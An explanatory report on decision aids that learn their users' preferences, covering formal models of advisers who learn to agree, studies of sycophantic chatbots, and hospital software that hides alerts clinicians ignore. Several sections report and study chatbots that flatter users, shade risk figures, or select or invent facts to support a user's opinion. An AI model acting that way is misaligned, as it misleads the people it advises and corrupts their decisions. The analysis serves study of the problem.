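# Decision-support AI that learns its user's preferences, and whether it still serves as a check

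## What a decision aid can learn about its user, and what makes an adviser a check

A decision aid is software that informs, recommends or warns but leaves the decision to a person. Hospitals, banks and offices have used decision aids for decades, and a growing share are personalised, meaning that their output changes according to the information they hold about the individual user. Personalisation can make advice more useful, but it may also remove objections that the user needed to hear. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed.

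A prescribing alert is one of the simpler decision aids. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software checks the order against the patient's record and warns the doctor if the drug clashes with an allergy or another medicine. The doctor can change the order or dismiss the warning. If the software logs dismissals, it can stop showing each doctor the warnings that doctor nearly always dismisses.

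An automated investment adviser starts with a questionnaire. The client enters an income, a goal, the number of years until the money is needed and a likely reaction to losses, and the software turns the answers into a mix of shares and bonds. Much depends on the client's risk appetite, which is how much risk a person is willing to take for a given gain. (Financial firms also call it risk tolerance, and they distinguish it from risk capacity, the loss a person could bear whatever they are willing to risk.)

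A chatbot with memory can learn the widest range of things about its user, because people ask it about anything and it carries notes from one conversation to the next. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the October 2026 version has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. The subsection states an aim, and as *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) points out, OpenAI concedes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

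People already consult AI about large decisions. Deloitte's 2026 Global Human Capital Trends survey found that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions. That figure is self-reported, and "regularly" may not mean much use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week across all purposes.

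Executives' trust in the answers also matters. The research company Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI in August 2026. Among executives, 32.8% said they trust AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of workers who manage nobody (Peck, 2026, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*). Executives were also more than twice as likely as workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*). Charter asked about trust and did not observe whether anyone followed the advice. If executives do follow it, software is replacing a colleague who might have objected.

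### What the software can learn, and what it can change

A decision aid can learn its user's values, beliefs and habits, which are easy to confuse. Values are the user's goals and appetite for risk. Beliefs are what the user takes to be true, such as that a drug is safe or that a market will grow. Habits are patterns in how the user handles advice, such as which warnings they read and which recommendations they accept.

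Software usually has better data on a user's habits than on anything else about them, because it logs every click. But a habit can have several causes. A doctor who keeps dismissing a warning that a drug can cause long-term kidney damage may be treating dying patients, for whom comfort matters more, so the dismissals express a value. Or the doctor may wrongly think that the drug does not harm the kidneys. Or the warning may appear at the end of a long shift. The log looks the same in all three cases, but only the first is a good reason to stop the warnings.

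Decision aids also differ in how they use this information. They can change their tone, such as by writing bluntly for a blunt user, or change the order of their answers. They can also recommend a different option, state different facts and probabilities, or give no advice at all. A change of tone rarely does harm. Changing the order needs more care, since a user may miss a risk in the last line of a long answer even though every line is accurate. Withheld advice is the hardest change for a user to notice, because nothing on the screen shows that a warning is missing.

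Users may not be able to see which parts of an answer their history has shaped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the new guidance on context as saying that the model should use a person's history to adjust its answers, without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request, and should work the information in silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but it also makes it harder for a user to tell whether an answer fits their goals or their mistakes.

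### Two managers

Suppose two managers, Ada and Ben, are each deciding whether to launch a product. The launch earns $1 million if it succeeds and loses $3 million if it fails. The true chance of failure is 20%.

Ada knows and accepts this. A dollar matters equally to her whether the launch succeeds or fails, so her expected gain, in millions of dollars, is 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.2. She launches because this is positive.

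Ben's division would be short of money after a failure, and a dollar would then matter 4.75 times as much to him as after a success, so he should be far more careful than Ada. But he wrongly believes that the chance of failure is 5%, which makes his sum 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4.75 × 3, or about 0.24, so he launches too. With the true figure of 20%, it would have been 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 4.75 × 3 = −2.05, and he would have called the launch off. Ben's risk appetite is lower than Ada's, since she would go ahead with this launch at any chance of failure up to 25%, while his limit is about 6.6%.

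A good adviser tells both managers that the chance of failure is 20%, then recommends the launch to Ada and advises Ben against it. The recommendations differ because they depend partly on how much a loss should count against a gain, which each manager must decide. An adviser that talked Ada out of the launch because of its own dislike of risk would be replacing her values with its own.

The chance of failure is 20% whichever manager asks. If an adviser shades the figure towards 5% because Ben would like to hear that, the false figure leads him to approve a launch that he would reject, by his own priorities, if he knew the true risk. This undoes the benefit of tailoring the advice to his values.

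In practice the line is less clear. Ada may be spending shareholders' money, in which case their appetite for risk matters too. People also regret things they seemed to want. The 2026 Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and also against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI says the model should raise overlooked consequences and leave the choice to the user. With Ben, the model would give him the 20% figure, point out that it is well above the risk he seems willing to take, and let him decide. In a similar example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks whether to buy a company's stock, and the approved reply offers to make the case both for and against it.

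### What makes an adviser a check

A check is an adviser whose objections depend on the merits of the decision rather than on what the decision-maker wants to hear. The merits include the person's goals but not their enthusiasm, so an adviser can favour the launch for Ada, oppose it for Ben despite his enthusiasm, and still be a check on both of them.

This definition suggests a test with two parts. In the first, the project and Ben's goals stay the same, and only how keen he sounds changes. A check's objections should stay the same. In the second, Ben stays the same, and the true chance of failure drops from 20% to 2%. A check's objections should disappear, because the launch is then a good one even for Ben. An adviser that objects to everything fails the second part, and is no more of a check than one that agrees with everything. TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, a guide for business leaders,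 recommends something similar for chatbots: present the same facts in neutral, favourable and unfavourable terms, and if the conclusion shifts, the framing is driving the analysis.

Dissent, meaning advice that opposes the option the user favours, is easy to count but hard to interpret. Suppose an aid learns that Ada accepts risks of 20% and stops advising her against them. She loses nothing, provided the aid still states the risk. But if the aid makes the same change for Ben, he loses advice that would have changed his mind. Dissent falls by the same amount in both cases, so a study that only counts objections cannot show whether the aid has stopped being a check.

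Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the evidence supports. Training on users' approval can produce it, and *SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI acknowledging this about one of its models. A chatbot can be sycophantic without any stored knowledge of the user. If a manager types "explain why divestment is correct", an example from TechTarget, the question already contains the answer, and a chatbot with no memory can repeat it. An aid can also personalise its advice without being sycophantic, for example by using everything it has stored about Ben to explain the 20% figure in terms he will take seriously. The worry is about a system that tends to agree and also has a long record of what its user likes to hear.

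### Why choices alone do not show which manager the system is serving

To advise Ada and Ben properly, the software has to tell them apart, and their choices may not be enough to do that. Ada sees a 20% risk of failure, so she launches whenever 0.80 × gain is larger than 0.20 × loss, which means whenever the gain is more than a quarter of the loss. Ben sees a 5% risk but gives losses 4.75 times as much weight, so he launches whenever 0.95 × gain is larger than 0.05 × 4.75 × loss, which gives the same threshold. As long as they keep these estimates, they make the same choice at any stakes. Offering them insurance against failure would not separate them either, because they would pay the same price for it. But if Ben had the right figure of 20%, he would need a gain of nearly 1.2 times the loss to launch.

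Such a match always exists, though this one may look contrived. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives a short proof. In the standard theory of choice, a person ranks options by multiplying the probability they give to each outcome by the value they place on it, then adding up the results. If we replace the person's probabilities with any others and rescale the values to compensate, every total stays the same, and so does every choice. Economists have usually avoided this problem by assuming that money is worth the same to a person whatever happens, which isn't true of Ben. Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory, admitted in a letter that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

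Methods that infer goals from behaviour have the same problem. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey these methods in economics and machine learning in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They show that a person's behaviour provides fewer numbers than are needed to fully describe their preferences and beliefs. For someone who faces two situations with two possible actions in each, their formula gives 2 numbers from behaviour, while a full description needs 11. A model can even fit the person's behaviour perfectly by treating how often they do something as a measure of how much they value it. An aid built this way would interpret every mistake Ben makes as a preference.

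One common remedy is to assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This is an unfortunate assumption for a decision aid, because it makes Ben indistinguishable from Ada. If Ben launches when the true risk is 20%, the assumption implies that he accepts a 20% risk, whatever he believed the risk to be.

Learning from choices can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a model that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and whose recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Most drivers presumably know the roads they use fairly well. Learning from choices is a problem when the user's beliefs are wrong and the advice is supposed to correct them, because a system can predict perfectly that Ben will launch without being able to determine whether he should.

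A longer record of the same kind does not help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a proof that applies directly to the managers. Two possible users may have identical histories even though one should be advised to "launch" and the other to "hold". A procedure that works only from the history has the same chance of advising "launch" to both users, and likewise for "hold". Because those two chances cannot add up to more than one, the procedure gives at least one of the users the wrong advice at least half the time, however long the history is.

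The proof covers passive observation, and there are ways around it. The simplest is to ask Ben what he thinks the chance of failure is. Another is to tell him that it is 20% and see whether he changes his mind. Knowing what a person is aiming for also helps. Rawat and Rust note that researchers have been able to work out what professional tennis players believe about their serves because it is safe to assume that a server wants to win the game. Watching people in sufficiently different circumstances can help too. If both managers knew that a similar launch had a 10% chance of failure, Ada would go ahead and Ben would not.

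Until the software has this sort of information, one of its possible mistakes is worse than the other. If it treats Ada like Ben, she reads a warning she didn't need, but if it makes the opposite mistake, Ben launches without a warning he needed. That is a reason to keep warning in doubtful cases, although people stop reading warnings when many of them are needless.

### Three claims that can be tested

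The worry about decision aids that adapt to their users combines three claims. Each needs its own evidence.

1. Adaptation reduces dissent. An aid with information about its user opposes the user's favoured option less often than the same aid without it. Researchers can test this by running identical cases with and without the information. To count against the aid, the missing objections must be ones that had merit, as they did for Ben.
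2. Reduced dissent worsens decisions. A test needs outcomes, or at least cases with a known right answer. The claim could fail even where adaptation does reduce dissent, because users may ignore objections anyway or hear them from somebody else. Nor does agreeable software always leave people where they started: TechTarget cites a 2026 working paper from Carnegie Mellon University in which the AI was measurably sycophantic and still moved participants, on average, away from their starting positions.
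3. Design can prevent this. An aid might, for instance, fit its recommendation to each manager's risk appetite while stating the 20% to both, whatever their past reactions to bad news. A fair trial would ask whether Ben still hears the objection and acts on it, and also whether Ada still gets advice that suits her and goes on using the aid.

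## Formal models: what independent advice is worth and how agreement reduces it

A formal model can show what has to be true for an adviser to drift towards agreement. It can also show how much users lose when a decision aid drops objections they needed, but not how often this happens.

### What an approval tells the user

Suppose Ada now has 100 plans. Half would succeed and half would fail, but she cannot tell which are which. Her adviser approves 80% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones, so 40 good plans and 10 bad ones are approved. An approved plan therefore has an 80% chance of being good. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, gives the same answer: 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

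Now suppose the adviser learns that Ada likes approval, and starts to approve 95% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones. On average it approves 47.5 good plans and 40 bad ones, so an approval raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to only 54%. The size of this increase depends on the ratio of the two approval rates, which was 4 to 1 before and is now less than 1.2 to 1.

The adviser now rejects far fewer plans, 12.5 instead of 50, but its objections are as well founded as before. At both the old and new rates, 20% of the rejected plans are good (2.5 out of 12.5 at the new rates). Someone who audits the adviser by checking whether its objections are sound will therefore find nothing wrong.

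The cost to Ada depends on whether she notices the change in her adviser. As in the earlier launch, each plan gains $1 million if it succeeds and loses $3 million if it fails, so she needs at least a 75% chance of success. With the original adviser, she launches the 50 approved plans and makes 40 × 1 − 10 × 3 = $10 million. If she notices the change, she launches nothing, because approved plans now have only a 54% chance of success, and she makes nothing. If she doesn't notice, she still treats each approval as an 80% chance of success and loses 40 × 3 − 47.5 × 1 = $72.5 million. Noticing prevents the loss but doesn't recover the $10 million, because the approvals no longer contain the information she needs to earn it. She might notice that the share of plans approved has risen from 50% to 87.5%, but a run of better plans would look much the same.

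### A second estimate with the same mistakes

Suppose the user and the aid each estimate a number, such as what a project will cost. Both are right on average, and both have a typical error (standard deviation) of σ. The user's gain from averaging the two estimates depends on whether their errors are correlated, meaning that the user and the aid tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases. If ρ is the correlation, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

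If each opinion has a typical error of σ = 10, averaging two opinions with unrelated errors cuts the variance from 100 to 50 and the typical error to 7.1, a reduction of 29%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 90 and the typical error to 9.5, a reduction of about 5%.

The user is likely to get the opposite impression, because the aid whose estimate is worth less agrees with the user more closely. The gap between the two estimates has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the typical gap is 14.1 when the errors are unrelated and 6.3 when the correlation is 0.8.

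Adding advisers helps little if they all share the same errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent advisers is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For n equally accurate advisers whose errors have the same correlation ρ between each pair, that number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, two advisers are worth 1.11 independent ones and ten are worth 1.22. However many advisers the user adds, the equivalent number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 1.25 in this case.

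Human experts often agree closely. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts' opinions in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Some of this agreement comes from experts all being right, so their errors may be less correlated than their opinions. Broomell and Budescu also describe Robin Hogarth's result that a new expert who lowers the group's average correlation can add more than one who is individually more accurate.

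Language models share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single model did about as well as, or better than, the whole panel. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 model judges checking product labels for online shops were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although that panel beat every individual judge. Correlations were higher between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between families (0.34).

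Shared errors also make unanimous mistakes far more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. If the simulation's underlying scores have a correlation of 0.5, all 14 are wrong about once in 66 questions.

A manager who asks a second chatbot to check the first therefore gets less than a full second opinion. But these figures measure the correlation between different models' errors. Personalisation would change the correlation between an aid's errors and its user's, which could be much higher if the aid learned its judgments from that user.

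### What a copy of the user can correct

A copy of a judge often does better than the judge, although by this reasoning an aid that imitates its user should be nearly worthless. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 861 patients' scores on a personality questionnaire with 11 scales. Goldberg copied each psychologist with the weighted sum of the scales that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' real diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical copy's correlated 0.31.

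The improvement is small, but it turned up repeatedly. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports that the copy was more accurate than the judge for 26 of Goldberg's 29 psychologists, and for every judge in a study where graduate students predicted other students' grades. The only published exception Dawes knew of involved bank loan officers predicting bankruptcies, where the officers classified 74% of firms correctly and their copies 72%. Goldberg later rescaled the skewed financial ratios in those data and found that 72% of the copies were more accurate than the officers they were modeled on.

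Copies are more accurate than the judges they imitate because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two days, while a weighted sum always rates it the same. Goldberg's equations separate this inconsistency from the rest of the judge's error. The copy's accuracy is G × R. R is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the scales, which was 0.46. G measures how closely the results of the judge's weights match those of the best weights, and for the typical psychologist it was 0.68. The copy's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. To get the psychologist's own accuracy, we multiply this by 0.77, a measure of how predictable the ratings are, which gives 0.24. We then add about 0.04 for valid patterns that a weighted sum misses, for a total of about 0.28.

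Copying the judge raises the 0.77 to 1 and leaves the 0.68 unchanged. The copy's weights come from the judge's ratings, so if a psychologist always gives one scale too much weight, the copy does too. Here, that bias limited accuracy more than noise did. Removing the noise raised accuracy by 0.03, while a formula that added three of the scales and subtracted two others reached 0.44. Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which raised accuracy to 0.35. A model of this average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the model had little left to correct.

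In the cost-estimate example, if the user's error variance is 100, with 80 from fixed habits of judgment and 20 from noise, a model that perfectly copies those habits removes the noise and has a typical error of √80, or 8.9. That is better than averaging the user's estimates with those of an equally accurate judge whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the user's (9.5), but worse than averaging them with those of an equally accurate, independent judge (7.1).

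An aid that has learned to imitate its user can still serve as a limited check. For example, it can warn a doctor at the end of a long shift that a prescription differs from the ones they normally write. But it cannot flag Ben's 5% figure as wrong, because he consistently believes it.

### Why an adviser learns to agree

These calculations take the adviser's behaviour as given. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains how a firm that wants good information can end up paying for agreement. Investigating a question takes effort, so the firm wants to reward an employee who does it well. If nobody can observe the right answer in time, the firm has to judge the employee's report by comparing it with the supervisor's opinion. The employee then earns most by predicting that opinion.

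Suppose Ben's analyst finds that a launch has a 20% chance of failure, and Ben rewards reports that come close to his own estimate. If the analyst has no idea what Ben thinks, the best guess at his estimate is 20%, because Ben is studying the same launch and should come somewhere near the truth. The analyst therefore reports honestly even though Ben rewards agreement. Now suppose the analyst hears a rumour that Ben's estimate is 5%, and trusts the rumour and the evidence equally as guides to that estimate. The best guess becomes 12.5%, so the analyst reports 12.5%. An analyst who knows that Ben's estimate is 5% reports 5%, and Ben learns nothing from the report.

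The reward is the same in all three cases, and the advice gets worse as the analyst learns more about Ben. Training a chatbot on its users' ratings can have the same effect, since users tend to rate agreement highly. A user profile, the stored information about a user that a system consults when it answers, then has the same role as the rumour.

In Prendergast's model, the firm has to choose between effort and honesty. It may do best to avoid performance pay and accept less effort. The pressure to conform also tends to move decisions to the top of the organisation. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that the firm has to choose, showing that a well-designed contract can get the employee both to work and to report truthfully. If they are right, conformity results from how the firm sets the reward and can be avoided. Where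 outcomes eventually become known, as they do for forecasts and many diagnoses, developers of decision aids can also score the advice against the outcome instead of against the user's opinion.

An adviser may also bend a recommendation to get it accepted. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser knows more than the boss about several projects, and the boss can reject them all. The two have the same preferences among the projects, but the adviser ignores what the boss would gain by rejecting them all. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive to the boss, the adviser leans towards projects that look better, even if another project would be better for both of them. An aid trained to predict acceptance rather than benefit could lean the same way.

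### What a dissenting adviser adds

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) shows when Ben should look for an adviser who disagrees with him and when he shouldn't. In its model, a boss and an adviser both want the decision to match the truth, but they start with different opinions about what the truth is, and each knows the other's opinion. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence and may not find any. The adviser can hide evidence but can't falsify it, so when the adviser reports nothing, the boss can't tell whether there was nothing to report or something is being hidden.

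In this model, disagreement gives the adviser a reason to hide evidence. An adviser who thinks a project needs a bigger budget than the boss does will withhold some of the evidence for a smaller one. The boss expects this and treats silence as a sign that the evidence pointed to a smaller budget. A like-minded adviser hides nothing, so if every adviser worked equally hard, the boss should choose the like-minded one.

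Dissenters work harder, however, because they expect the evidence to persuade the boss. Suppose the boss thinks a project needs a budget of 100 and the adviser thinks it needs 110. Each gives their own guess a variance of 100, and evidence would move each of them halfway towards what it indicates. The loss from a wrong budget is the square of the error. For a like-minded adviser, finding evidence that the boss will also see reduces the expected loss by 50, because it reduces uncertainty. The dissenter gains this 50 and also gains from narrowing the disagreement. Without evidence, the boss will choose a budget that the dissenter thinks is wrong by 10, which adds 100 to the loss the dissenter expects. With evidence, the disagreement shrinks to 5 and adds only 25. The dissenter's total gain is therefore 125, which gives them two and a half times as much reason to search. When the search is private,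 dissenters have another motive, because the boss will be suspicious if they come back with nothing.

Che and Kartik prove that the boss does better with an adviser who disagrees at least a little than with a like-minded one. A small disagreement makes the adviser put in meaningfully more effort, while the adviser hides so little that the loss is negligible. The boss must also keep the power to decide, because an adviser who can make the decision has nobody to persuade and less reason to search for information.

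The result applies to differences of opinion about the facts. An adviser who shares the boss's opinion but has different preferences still has a reason to search for evidence, to avoid the boss's suspicion. But this adviser doesn't expect evidence to close the gap between them, and so lacks the motive to persuade. A difference in preferences can increase an adviser's effort when the adviser also has a different opinion that points the same way, but a slight difference in preferences alone may not help the boss at all. This gives some support to an aid that adopts Ben's risk appetite but disputes his 5% estimate.

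It is doubtful how far the argument applies to software, because disagreement helps only by making the adviser search harder. If an aid searches equally hard whatever its user believes, disagreement only gives it a reason to hide evidence, and the model favours the like-minded adviser. In the model, that adviser discloses everything it finds, including evidence that the boss is wrong. An aid that hides unwelcome evidence in order to agree would withhold information as a dissenting adviser does, without searching harder for it.

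### Conversations with an agreeable chatbot

Two models from 2026 describe a user who repeatedly talks with a chatbot that agrees too readily. Both assume the user reasons perfectly, so any false belief comes from the chatbot's replies and not from carelessness or wishful thinking.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who is trying to find out whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. She starts out 50% confident that it is true. In each of 100 rounds she voices an opinion, chosen at random with a probability that matches her current confidence in it. The chatbot draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one. An impartial chatbot picks the fact at random. A sycophantic one gives whichever answer best supports the opinion she just voiced,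 inventing it if necessary. The simulation counts how often she becomes at least 99% confident of the false answer.

Users almost never become convinced of the false answer when the chatbot is impartial. The rate rises with the share of replies that are sycophantic, and the increase is detectable even at a share of 10%. When every reply is sycophantic, half of all users end up convinced of the false answer, because the replies only amplify whatever opinion each user happened to voice first. Fanous and colleagues, whom Chandra and colleagues cite, measured sycophancy rates of 50–70% in leading models in 2025.

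Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduces the problem but does not remove it. If a user voices the false opinion, an always agreeable chatbot that never lies can support her whenever at least one of its two facts points the wrong way, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). An impartial chatbot would give her a supporting fact 40% of the time. Once she is more than about 71% confident of the false answer, most of the agreeable chatbot's replies will support it, and the conversation tends to move her further from the truth. Studies of recommender systems look for a similar feedback loop.

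Warning users also helps. In another version of the model, users know exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but have to work out how often it is sycophantic. Far fewer of them become certain of something false, and a very sycophantic chatbot is less dangerous than a moderately sycophantic one because users soon recognize the sycophancy. Sycophancy in 10–50% of replies still raises the rate of false certainty above its level with an impartial chatbot. For these users, a chatbot that selects true facts is more misleading than one that invents them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

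The result depends on the chatbot being the simulated user's only source. She never asks a colleague, reads a newspaper or acts on her belief and sees what happens, and any of these would give her evidence that does not depend on what she has just said. A manager who consults a board, a finance department and a competitor's results is better protected. On the other hand, the simulated chatbot has no memory of the user and responds only to her latest statement. A chatbot with a user profile could begin agreeing before the user had voiced an opinion.

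Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a similar result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, a user forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence and tells the chatbot, which replies with examples of what the world would look like if the hypothesis were true. The user mistakes these for examples of what the world is like. Suppose the initial evidence makes explanation A 30% likely and explanation B 70% likely. After long conversations, about 30% of users will be convinced of A and 70% of B, whichever is correct. The users' average belief is no closer to the truth, but nearly all of them have become certain.

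Batista and Griffiths also tested the idea on 557 people, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess and how confident they were, and it showed them new sequences that fitted the rule. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which refutes it. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences.

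| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a fixed list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To refute the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (standard GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise the participant's thinking, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. Participants who used the standard chatbot, which had no instructions to please anyone, did about as badly as those whose chatbot had instructions to confirm every guess.

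The evidence is stronger for an effect on confidence than on discovery of the rule. People whose guesses the chatbot refuted ended up much less confident than those whose guesses it confirmed, but the difference in how many found the rule (14.1% against 8.4%) could easily be chance. Sequences that ignored the guess worked best, which suggests that people gained more from evidence that did not depend on their opinion than from deliberate opposition. However, 16.1% of the group that saw these sequences dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses were confirmed. The puzzle was also abstract, took about five minutes and had no stakes. People may be less willing to change their minds on questions they already know something about.

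### Advisers who push back against the user's AI

A manager's other advisers may know that the manager also consults a chatbot and change their advice because of it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who wants the user's final judgment to match a particular target. The user sometimes also consults a personal AI, and their final judgment is a weighted average of their own view and whatever advice they received. The adviser knows how often the user consults the AI, how much weight the user gives it and what it will answer.

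The adviser's best response is to exaggerate in the opposite direction. Suppose Ben estimates 5%, his chatbot agrees, and he gives every estimate equal weight, including his own. His analyst wants him to end up at the true figure of 20%. If Ben never asks the chatbot, the analyst should report 35%, because the average of 5 and 35 is 20. If he always asks it, the analyst should report 50%, because the average of 5, 5 and 50 is 20. If he asks it half the time, the best single report is about 40%, which leaves Ben at about 22% when he hasn't asked the chatbot and 17% when he has.

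In general, the adviser exaggerates more as the user consults the AI more often. The adviser's loss, measured by how far the user's final judgment is from the target, is zero if the user never or always consults the AI and highest in between. In Ben's case, the loss is highest when the user consults the AI 60% of the time. Liu and Sinchaisri also consider advisers whose profession or regulator forbids them to distort a recommendation. Such an adviser can instead spend money to become more trusted, and whether that is worth the cost depends partly on how often the user consults the AI.

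Even when Ben ends up at exactly 20%, the analyst's report is no longer an estimate of the risk, and a colleague who read it without knowing about the chatbot would be badly misled. The model also applies to an adviser with something to sell, who may steer Ben towards a figure other than the true risk. The model assumes that Ben takes the 50% at face value. If he suspected that the analyst was exaggerating, he would discount the figure, and the analyst might exaggerate further.

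The model assumes that the adviser can predict the AI's answer because anyone can put the same question to the same tool. This is plausible if the chatbot gives everyone similar answers. But if Ben's chatbot draws on years of conversations with him, the analyst may get an answer of 20% when Ben gets 5%, and will not know that there is anything to correct.

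## Records from hospitals: alerts that learn which warnings a clinician ignores

Doctors dismiss, or "override", most of the warnings that hospital prescribing software shows them. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports override rates as high as 96%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts they received in 2023. The rate was 98.5% even when the patient's recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

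Many of these overrides are correct, because many of the warnings are wrong. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records behind 382 medication alerts at an emergency department in Seoul and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically appropriate for the patient. The study covered 20 types of alert chosen because physicians often overrode them, so the proportion of all alerts that are appropriate may be higher. In Birmingham, only 9.7% of the allergy alerts were about the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and 70% went off for patients who had already received the drug in question.

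The danger is alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to warnings after seeing many irrelevant ones. It can spread from one type of alert to others, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018). Pointless allergy warnings may therefore also make doctors miss a serious drug interaction. Physicians in Birmingham told researchers that they often know when a false alarm is coming and pick a meaningless reason to get past it. In Seoul, physicians overrode 15 of 28 appropriate alerts.

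Removing bad warnings can make the remaining ones more effective, because even a sound warning is little use as a check if nobody reads it. Graafsma and colleagues cite a trial in intensive care units that turned off all drug interaction alerts except those clinically relevant in that setting. High-risk drug combinations fell by 12%. Software can instead choose warnings by predicting which ones a particular doctor will respond to. The hospital's interest in fewer alerts may then conflict with the patient's interest in a second opinion.

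### How SmartCDS works

SmartCDS, a system at New York University's hospitals, hides alerts that a clinician will probably ignore. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* and believe it was the first machine-learning system of this kind to go into use. The hospitals had gone from 13 interruptive alerts for clinicians in 2012 to 107 in 2018. The team started with one alert, a reminder to offer eligible patients a shingles vaccine.

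The data covered 695,311 alerts shown to 780 clinicians between January 2017 and March 2019. Clinicians interacted with the alert in 16% of cases and ordered the vaccine in 5%. Individual clinicians' interaction rates ranged from 0% to 92%, so the team gave the model a history of each clinician's behaviour. This included their response rate over the past month and over a longer period, how many patients they had recently seen, and their role and specialty. The model also used the patient's demographics, earlier alerts and vaccine orders. The clinician's history had the most weight in decisions to suppress an alert.

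The model learned to predict whether the clinician would interact with the alert or order the vaccine. Interactions included opening the order form, postponing the reminder, overriding it and recording that the patient had refused. The model therefore predicts whether an alert will get any reaction, not whether the patient should have the vaccine.

Given one visit where the clinician responded to the alert and one where they didn't, the model ranked the two correctly about 92% of the time. In a simulation on past data, the model's lower-ranked half contained 6,490 alerts, of which clinicians had ignored 6,475. The team estimated that hiding the lower-ranked half of alerts would reduce vaccine orders by about 1%, and agreed with clinical staff to hide them.

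Every day, the system added the previous day's data, retrained the model and reset the cutoff so that half of the alerts would score below it. It then scored the next day's appointments and suppressed the alerts below the cutoff. Because the cutoff depends on a fixed share of alerts, the system would keep hiding about half of them even if every clinician became more responsive. It made an exception for a patient's first primary care visit, and it could not yet handle walk-in visits.

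The pilot lasted six weeks in early 2019, with the system on and off in alternate weeks. It suppressed 43.7% of potential alerts.

| Weekly average | System off | System on |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 6,124 | 3,541 |
| Alerts that got a response | 1,162 | 1,118 |
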